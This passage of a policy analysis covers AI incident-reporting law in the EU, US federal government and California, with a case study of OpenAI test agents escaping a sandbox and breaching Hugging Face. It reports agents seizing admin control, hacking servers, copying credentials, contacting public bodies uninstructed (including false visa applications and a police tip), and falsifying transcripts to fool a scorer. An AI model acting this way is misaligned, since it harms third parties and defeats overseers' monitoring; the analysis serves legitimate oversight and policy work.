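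The other two items can wait for a later report and are likely to reveal more secrets. One is an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and how its safeguards were bypassed. For an attack on a model, this could amount to instructions for repeating it. For a failure that began in training, a good analysis would describe the training. The other is any related pattern in the developer's monitoring data, which may include near misses. The Code doesn't require developers to report near misses unconnected to a serious incident.

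Developers may redact their reports only as far as other EU law requires. Data-protection law might oblige them to remove a customer's name, for example, but the Code does not generally permit them to remove trade secrets. A company that wants to protect its training method from competitors therefore has to rely on the officials who read the report to keep it confidential. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm is unsure whether that will hold in practice.

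### Article 78

Article 78 applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, they must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain so as to protect five interests "in particular":

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective application of the Act, including inspections and investigations;
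- "public and national security interests";
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The first item protects any person or company, so it covers the freight company's confidential information as well as the developer's. California's sharing clause mentions only the developer's cybersecurity. But Article 78 doesn't address the public's need to know about a hazard or provide a rule for officials to follow when two of the five interests conflict.

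The article protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Margoni and King (2026) interpret this as making confidentiality subject to the directive's boundaries on lawful disclosure and the public interest. The exception doesn't oblige anyone to release anything, so it would help a journalist who had obtained a leaked report more than an official deciding whether to publish one.

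Officials must request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, protect it against intruders, and delete it once they no longer need it. These precautions are sensible, since a store of root-cause analyses from every major developer would be an attractive target, and the experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of attacks on the reporting infrastructure itself. But if officials delete a training detail when they close a case, they cannot compare it with a similar failure three years later, and nobody can request it from them. The Code requires developers to keep their own documentation for at least five years, but the public has no right to ask a company for it.

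Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because officials may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access merely by claiming it is secret. The first point misreads the article, which applies "strictly necessary" to what officials may request, not to what they may disclose. The second point is more convincing. Article 78 does not require a company to mark which passages are secret or explain why, so an official who receives a forty-page report may find it easier to treat all of it as confidential.

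The rule on consultation is badly drafted. Authorities that have exchanged information in confidence may not disclose it "without prior consultation" of the national authority that supplied it and of the deployer, the organisation using the AI system. The sentence adds two conditions: that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use the system for certain high-risk purposes, and that disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. On one reading, these conditions apply to the whole duty, so a Dutch official could disclose details of a faulty hiring tool without consulting the French authority that sent them. On the other, they apply only to consulting the deployer, so the official would always have to consult the French authority. A cautious official would do so either way. But this article would not allow France to veto the disclosure, because it requires consultation,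 not consent.

AI systems used by police and border authorities have further protection. Under this rule, authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data about law enforcement. If a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system of this kind, the technical documentation must stay on that authority's premises. Market surveillance authorities can demand immediate access or a copy, but only their staff with the right security clearance may read it.

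Article 78 preserves officials' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could therefore use its ordinary powers to tell several developers about a dangerous flaw without first resolving every claim of secrecy. The Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Under such an agreement, the Commission could send a report to a US federal regulator, but sending one to California would be harder because the article refers to the regulators of "third countries" and may not cover a US state. California's own list of recipients leaves out foreign regulators, so neither law clearly allows the two offices that receive frontier developers' reports to compare them.

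### How a journalist could ask for a report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and anyone who lives in the EU, a right to documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Companies and other organisations with a registered office in the EU have the same right. Applicants need not give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

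The regulation's exceptions fall into two groups. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however much the public would gain from reading the document. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The Commission may therefore have to release even a trade secret if the public interest is strong enough. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such override.

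Suppose the developer in the invented example reported the break-in to the AI Office in March, and a reporter in Lisbon asks for the report in April. Suppose also that several governments use the program whose flaw the agent exploited, and that the root-cause analysis traces the break-in to a training method that rewarded the agent for finishing tasks even when it got around access controls.

The Commission would usually consult the developer first. The developer would object to releasing the training method, and the Commission would have to decide whether release would really harm the developer's commercial interests. If so, the reporter could argue that other companies may train agents the same way and that their customers need to know, and the Commission would have to weigh that argument. It might reasonably release the sentence explaining that the reward encouraged the agent to get around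 controls, and withhold the figures a rival would need to copy the training method.

The flaw is treated differently. In April many government computers still lack the repair, so the Commission could refuse on grounds of public security. The reporter might point out that hospitals use the same program and that their staff don't know they are exposed. That would be a good reason for the Commission to warn the hospitals, but the regulation doesn't allow it to justify giving the reporter the document.

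By September nearly everyone has installed the repair. An exception applies only as long as the document's content justifies it, so a second request for the description of the flaw should succeed unless another exception applies. The training method may still be valuable, and the commercial exception can last for decades. The Commission must release any parts of a document that no exception covers, so the public gets some of the benefit of a report split into separate fields. But the reporter has to know that the report exists and think to ask again.

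There is no separate exception for cybersecurity. A flaw that threatens government systems can come under public security, whereas a weakness in one freight company's booking system would more naturally count as a commercial interest, which a public interest can override. The Commission's choice between the two exceptions may therefore determine whether a document is released, and it has a reason to choose public security because the courts allow it more discretion there. In *Sison v Council* (2007), which concerned documents behind a decision to put a man on a terrorism list, the Court of Justice held that judges should review refusals on public security grounds only for a limited set of faults, such as inaccurate facts, inadequate reasons or a manifest error.

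The courts have been more demanding of companies that claim commercial secrecy. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed the agency to release a redacted clinical trial report against the manufacturer's wishes. It rejected the argument that the agency had to presume the whole report confidential, and expected the company to explain concretely how release would harm it. This is probably the most useful precedent for someone seeking an AI incident report, because both kinds of report combine safety findings with commercially valuable methods.

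Two other rulings suggest that the public-interest override is hard to use. In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), the General Court annulled a refusal to release studies of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. But it relied on a rule that presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and AI law has no equivalent. *Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (2021) concerned an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for border checks. The General Court held that the agency could not withhold general discussion of the ethics and legality of such technology but could protect material specific to the project. The Court of Justice dismissed an appeal in 2023.

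Applicants must also identify a specific public interest, because the courts don't accept a general appeal to transparency. That is difficult for a journalist who hasn't read the report. The Commission could also cite a stricter precedent from 2024, in which the Court of Justice held that neither the public nor the press has any right to incident information that national authorities hold under the EU's aviation-reporting law. But that law restricts the use of reports more tightly than Article 78 does. No court appears to have decided yet how Article 78 and Regulation 1049/2001 interact.

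The regulation covers only EU bodies. If a national authority holds a copy, that country's access law applies, and these laws vary. A member state can ask the Commission not to release a document the state supplied, but the Court of Justice has held that the state must base any objection on one of the regulation's exceptions.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission does not appear to have published any count or summary of the serious incident reports it has received, and the Act doesn't require one. The EU has no counterpart to California's annual report, limited as that report is. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists building public trust in AI among the purposes of Article 73. Reports seem unlikely to build trust if the public never learns how many there were or what officials did about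 them.

Most of what is known about the Commission's response to the summer's breaches comes from the press. According to GovAI, OpenAI had notified EU authorities that its agents had breached Hugging Face. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month.

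A formal investigation could produce a much better account of what happened, but it would make the reports harder to obtain while it lasted, because the Commission could then use the exception for investigations as well as the commercial one. The courts already let the Commission presume that releasing files from its merger and cartel inquiries would do harm, without examining each document, and it might seek the same treatment for AI cases. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to publish its decisions when it finds that a company broke the rules or makes a company's commitments binding, including the names of the parties and the main content. But that duty comes with the Office's powers over AI systems, and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be mainly about models in testing.

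The Next Web also reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. Article 2(6), in the text on AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, exempts models that a developer builds and puts into use purely for scientific research and development. This is a weak defence for a company that tests a model in order to sell it. Article 2(8) is more useful to developers because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. This exclusion seems to cover a test of an unreleased model from which an agent escapes.

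Those who think the Act does apply can point to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, which calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The Code also covers a model's entire life. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before release, so it applies to some models still in development. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which an agent meets when it enters a real company's network. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

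The developers have the stronger argument when the model was never released, because a recital explains a law but cannot override its articles, and the Code is voluntary. Their argument is much weaker if the tested model, or a close version of it, was already on sale. This distinction is odd, since the freight company suffers the same loss in either case. The Commission would also learn about some of the most informative failures only when developers chose to report them.

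### What secrecy buys, and who still does not hear

The best argument for professional secrecy is that the EU asks developers to reveal so much. It expects a full root-cause analysis, whereas California accepts a few plain sentences. Few companies would write a frank analysis if they expected competitors to read it. Reporting is compulsory, but the Code asks developers for information "to the best of their knowledge", which gives their lawyers ample room to be vague. Officials may therefore understand an incident better if they keep reports confidential than if they publish everything they receive. No published evidence yet shows whether confidentiality leads developers to tell the AI Office more.

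Secrecy also makes it easier for 27 countries to work together. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities as the reason for confidentiality. A German regulator that had persuaded a company to explain a failure would hesitate to send the explanation abroad if the recipient might publish it, and a common rule removes some of that worry. The benefit is still partly theoretical, because many countries have not settled who would receive the information. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to oversee the Act by June 2026.

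Both arguments concern what companies tell governments and what governments tell each other, not how other developers would learn to avoid the same failure. GovAI's brief criticises the EU's rules because they require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons across the industry. If the AI Office learned that a common way of training agents led them to break through access controls, it could keep that analysis to itself while five other companies used the same method. Article 78 allows the Office to warn them, and a developer can recommend a warning in its first report, but neither step is required.

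## The US federal government: guidance to disclose, and findings kept private

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that one of its AI agents has broken out of a test environment, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). During 2026, the White House and several agencies asked developers to report such events anyway and tell the public about them. In the same period, the government reportedly stopped publishing its own findings about the developers' models. The table lists the main steps in order.

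| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force for developers |
|---|---|---|
| June | Executive order on testing the most capable models before release | None, because testing is voluntary |
| June | Reported instruction to the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing evaluations | None; it applies to officials |
| August | White House framework for testing models, unpublished | Testing remains voluntary |
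| September | Accord on safety between President Trump and AI executives | None, though Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| 9 October | Demand that developers report incidents immediately | The White House calls it an obligation but has stated no penalty |
| 16 October | Guidance on incidents from three agencies | None, because the guidance is voluntary |
| 12 November | Reported advice that agencies limit liability for companies that report | None; it applies to agencies |
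| 7 December | White House instruction that regulators encourage companies to share cybersecurity information | None; it applies to agencies |

### The June order and the halt to published evaluations

Trump's June order favours voluntary cybersecurity tests of the most capable models before their wide release. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the scheme requires no licences or approvals, so a developer can decline a test and still release its model. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

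Miller reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, cited national security when he told the centre to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The tests would continue, but only officials would see the results. The evidence for this instruction is thin. Miller's article appeared on an investment website on 9 June and quotes neither the instruction nor any reply from Cairncross or the centre.

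An evaluation records what a model can do in a test. People need that information to make sense of an incident report, which records what the model did when something went wrong. Suppose the centre had found in May that a model could get through a common type of network barrier, and in July the model got through one and entered a hospital's computers. Anyone who had read the evaluation could ask why the developer still relied on that barrier, while anyone who hadn't would probably believe the developer if it said the failure was a surprise.

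Miller also suggests that companies which invest heavily in safety could lose an advantage if nobody can see their results. Keeping results private might weaken the testing programme, because a good public result is one of the few rewards for submitting a model voluntarily. But a company that expects a bad result may be more willing to submit its model if the result stays private, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

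### The unpublished testing framework

Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In September, CBS News reported that the White House had finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it.

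Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the results secret. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But it could still publish the subjects of the tests, the score that counts as dangerous, and the name of the official who decides what happens next. Without those facts, nobody outside the government and the participating companies can tell whether the tests would have caught the summer's escapes.

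A voluntary scheme is also easier to keep secret. A federal agency that wants to bind companies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and publish the final text. A voluntary framework does not require any of these steps. This spares developers a binding rule and the government a public argument, but smaller companies and independent researchers do not get the chance to point out mistakes in the tests.

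### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had contacted public bodies without being instructed to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of these incidents. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model then found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In another incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department.

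The dates below come from Hoefer and from Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios.

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | July |
| Anthropic detected it | No date reported | Late September |
| Anthropic told the affected body | 8 October | Early October |

The police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about it. A legal deadline would have helped little, because deadlines such as California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company with weak monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still tell a victim months late. The first visa application went unreported for about five months, but without a detection date we can't tell how much of the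 delay was due to poor monitoring and how much to a slow decision to report.

OpenAI's delay in Australia, by contrast, came after it had discovered the incident. Fischer and Presta write that the company knew one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, but waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened this delay.

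Neither of Anthropic's incidents seems to have involved much that needed protection. The State Department did not process any of the applications, and an official there told Axios that the model had not compromised the agency's systems. A basic account of the incidents reveals no training method that a rival could copy or flaw that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic's 9 October report, however, did not name the systems its models had used. The public learned of the State Department's involvement because one of its officials spoke to a reporter. A developer may have a good reason to keep a victim's name private, but the victim can choose to disclose it.

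### An obligation without a stated penalty

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had recently created, responded on the day Anthropic published its report. It said in a statement to Axios that developers had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. According to Aydogan, the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

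The task force's leaders then warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Their first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends on 12 February 2027. They put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

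The executive branch usually needs a statute or a contract to create a legal duty for a private company. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The accounts of the October demand do not identify any statute as its basis, so for now "obligation" seems to describe what the administration expects rather than what a court would enforce.

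Developers may comply anyway. Six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the September accord, committing to several layers of controls and audits. Tucker reports that technology companies were proposing ideas in August to keep their federal contracts. A company that hopes to sell models to the Pentagon has a strong commercial reason to answer its questions about incidents, but also a reason to describe its own failures as mildly as it can.

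Companies could also be less candid because one of the task force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. Nobody has yet explained which task force members will be able to read the reports it demands. California's Legislature, by contrast, moved incident reports from the Attorney General to an emergency agency that can't sue developers.

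### The October guidance

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at these companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

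The term "control incident" comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It refers to an agent's significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's explicit or implied limits. The limits must be meant to define the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies regard the agent as instructed, so the case falls outside the definition.

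The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that could have become control incidents but did not. If an agent found a way out of its test environment and an engineer happened to shut it down before it left, the developer would have a near miss to report.

These definitions are far broader than those in California or the EU, but the federal guidance is the only one of the three documents that companies are free to ignore. A control incident does not have to injure anyone, damage property or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies give unauthorised contact with outside parties as an example, which fits both the visa applications and the police tip. California's law would cover neither incident, and the EU's definition probably wouldn't either, because nothing suggests that either incident caused the kinds of serious harm it lists.

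The agencies largely leave developers to decide what counts as "significant". They ask each organisation to set its own criteria for now, and list a common severity score as future work. One developer might count every blocked attempt to reach the internet while another counts only successful ones, so readers could learn little from their totals about which company's agents behaved better.

The agencies have also described control incidents inconsistently. In a 20 October press release, the NSA (2026) wrote that these incidents involve significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance includes actions that affect nobody outside the developer. An engineer who relied on the press release might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test, which is the sort of failure other developers would most want to hear about.

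### What practices 8 to 10 ask of developers

The last three of the guidance's ten practices cover who should be told about an incident: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly".

Practice 8 matters most to victims. In the invented opening incident, it would have the developer contact the freight company whose customer records the agent copied. The agencies also want developers to set up channels for outsiders to report problems, so the freight company could report the intruder if it noticed it first. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. That seems fair, because a victim has no way to enforce a voluntary practice. A small freight company may never find out that its records were copied, whereas a government whose warning arrives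 in a general inbox after a month can at least complain in public.

Under practice 9, developers can tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about control incidents and near misses. They will have plenty to send if they follow the earlier practices. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis and a report on the lessons. Because the guidance is voluntary, a developer can keep the complete record, send the government one page, and leave out a training method or a customer's name without asking permission. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, expects developers to send the root-cause analysis to the regulator.

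Practice 10 goes further than the law in either California or the EU because it asks the developer itself to inform the public. When a developer publishes its own account, officials do not have to decide what to release or fear prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. The weakness is that the company chooses what to publish and when. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

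### Which agency holds the report

Guidance cannot exempt a report from the Freedom of Information Act, because Exemption 3 requires a statute. An agency can promise a developer confidentiality, which would strengthen a claim under Exemption 4 for commercial information. But Exemption 4 might not cover much of an account like the one about the visa applications, which contains little commercial information.

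The level of protection would also depend on which agency received the report. A 1959 law lets the NSA refuse to disclose information about its own activities, and courts accept that law as grounds for withholding records. CISA can rely on statutes that protect certain reports about cyberattacks, but these may not cover a control incident that involved no cyberattack. NIST has no general protection like the NSA's, so a report sent to all three agencies would be easiest for a journalist to obtain from NIST.

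Reports that went only to the White House might be even harder to obtain. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held in *Meyer v. Bush* (1993) that a presidential task force of senior officials was not an agency under the Act, because its job was to advise the President. The Super Intelligence Force might make the same argument. Reports in Michael's system would be easier to obtain if the Pentagon ran it, since the Pentagon is an agency, but officials there could classify a report whose release would damage national security.

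The Traffic Light Protocol is a simpler tool already in use for some of this. Security specialists use its markings to show how widely a document may be shared, from named individuals only to anyone at all. The guidance is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may pass it on. A developer could mark its description of the harm TLP:CLEAR and restrict the root-cause analysis to the agency's technical staff. However, recipients follow the markings voluntarily, and the markings do not change what records law requires an agency to release.

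Officials are still working out how to share what they learn. On 2 November NIST announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists "incident information sharing" as an area for future work. The guidance gave developers somewhere to send reports before NIST had decided how other developers would benefit from them.

### The November advice on liability

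Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the most dangerous for the companies that write them. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want those facts.

According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force tried to reduce that fear in November by advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents. Officials argued that existing standards for taking regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. The advice would soften the October demand, which included a threat against companies that stayed silent.

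Emergent is a software vendor, and its account relies on one unnamed official. It dates the meeting to 14 November but also calls it a Thursday meeting, and the Thursday that week was 12 November. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, confirms that the task force met on the 12th and discussed how to encourage reporting, but it does not mention a limit on liability. It also describes a different group of companies, operators in banking, energy and emergency services that suffer AI-powered attacks. The advice may therefore have been meant more for the victims of attacks than for model developers.

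The White House later told regulatory agencies, on 7 December, to review their policies on cybersecurity incidents and find lawful ways to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", as Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The government wants companies to report more and fear regulators less. The 12-month limit is still unconfirmed, as is whether it covers an AI developer whose own agent caused the damage.

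Secrecy limits who may read a company's incident report, while protection from liability limits what readers may do to the company because of it. If the developer in the freight incident received only secrecy, customers would learn nothing, but the agency could still use the report to fine the developer. If the developer received only a promise of no federal penalty, the agency could publish the full report. The freight company could then read it and sue, because a federal agency's promise does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

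For this reason, relief from regulators may not make developers much more open. A company that worries mainly about private lawsuits will still want to keep its reports secret. Companies may somewhat overestimate their legal risk, at least in criminal cases. Fischer and Presta argue that the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authority, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Ordinary negligence claims do not require that proof.

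The length of the protection also matters, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. A promise to hold back for 12 months would give companies little protection if an agency could use the report in the thirteenth month, but a great deal if it permanently covered every incident reported during the year. It is unclear from Emergent's account which would apply. The account also mentions no duty to publish. Relief from penalties would have been a reasonable offer in exchange for one, since a company that no longer has to fear a fine has one less reason to object when the government tells the public what happened.

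### The case for withholding, and who checks it

Some government findings should stay private. Like an incident report, an evaluation of an unreleased model could show a foreign intelligence service what the model can do and which systems it could break into. A finding that a safeguard blocked most attempts can also help an attacker if it describes the attempts that got through.

These reasons are strongest before a model's release. Afterwards, a foreign government can buy access and run its own tests, so it learns little from a general statement of the model's abilities. The reasons are weaker still for models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 the testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier for attackers to hijack. China probably learned little from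 this that it couldn't have found out itself, while American companies choosing a model learned something useful. If Miller's account is right and Cairncross halted all public evaluations, the halt went further than the security reasons justify.

A narrower rule would withhold details only while they were dangerous. But someone would have to decide when the danger had passed, and recent events raise doubts about whether that decision would be independent. On 8 November the Associated Press revealed that officials at the testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

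One innocent reason for such an arrangement is that a single escape can involve several agencies, and the White House is the natural place to coordinate them. The informality is more worrying because it may leave no clear record of who asked the centre for what. An administration that wants to reassure investors or favour one developer over another could press the centre to soften a finding.

Independence and publication can each partly make up for the lack of the other, so losing both is much worse than losing either. If the centre published its evaluations, outside experts could notice a conclusion that did not match the evidence, even if its staff answered to the White House. The public would have more reason to trust findings it couldn't read if the centre were firmly independent. The centre is part of NIST, one of the three agencies to which developers can now send their incident reports,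 so the same doubts apply to whatever the centre learns from those reports.

Outside auditors could fill some of the gap, and the October guidance recommends that developers work with them. However, Johnson reports that critics already think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. These groups can tell the public a good deal about a failure when a company gives them access, but they cannot require access, and they have no way to find out what the government has kept private.

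## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach was the first serious test of the reporting rules in California, the EU and Washington. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from companies that chose to disclose it.

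### From the first signs to the final reports

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and later that they could use it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that on-call staff linked the alert to the agents but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took it offline, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July.

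Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, they used login credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers and copy some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to study what the agents had done.

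Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public notice of the breach. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not yet identify the model behind it. It had already closed the flaws that the agents used to get in, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, which the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own inquiry. OpenAI (2026) admitted publicly on 21 July that its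 models were responsible.

Hugging Face published a post-mortem in late July that was 23 pages long, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff gave more details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026).

### Who learned what

The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts. Its information on contacts with governments also comes from KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a 10 August legislative hearing.

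| Who | What they learned, and when | Route | Did AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The attack, by 16 July; OpenAI's probable role, 20 July | Its own monitoring, then OpenAI | No |
| JFrog | One flaw on 6 July; the flaw that let the agents out, by 21 July | Private notice from OpenAI | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | OpenAI's role, 21 July; more in talks that had begun by 10 August | Public statements, then OpenAI | No, according to OES |
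| EU AI Office | The breach; the date is not public | Notice from OpenAI | Disputed |
| US law enforcement and federal agencies | The attack, by 16 July; OpenAI's role, by late July; lessons about safe testing, by 10 August | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No |
| Other developers | OpenAI's role, 21 July; technical lessons in August | Mainly public statements | No |
| The public | The attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July; the earlier warning signs, in August | Both companies, then METR and Redwood | No |

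OES's deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told the hearing that information about the summer's incidents had come from voluntary public disclosure. Publication prompted Anthropic to search its own test logs, which a private report to OES would not have done because SB 53 gives OES no way to pass a report to another developer.

### California's finding that no report was due

At the hearing, a legislator asked Snow whether OES had received any reports through its portal. Snow gave no number and said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not go through the four categories of critical safety incident.

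Three of them clearly don't fit. Two require a death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The third requires a catastrophic risk to materialise, and the damage was far below that scale.

The fourth category, deception, is harder to dismiss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Public discussion has tended to overlook or misdescribe this category. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking.

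In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the breach might meet some of the conditions for deception but doubted that it met all of them. In particular, they could not tell from the public record whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Wijk and colleagues largely answered that question in their August analysis. They found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read those records and fail them for cheating. A scorer seems little different from a control or a form of monitoring, since a developer would read the same records to find out what its agents had done, though OpenAI could argue that it is neither.

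The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach too remote from mass injury or billion-dollar damage, and SB 53 does not specify how to measure an increase in risk. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OES's conclusion was reasonable on 10 August and is probably still right, but it is less certain than Snow made it sound. In September, when the tampering was public knowledge, an OES spokesperson told the news site Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents, which is true but does not address deception.

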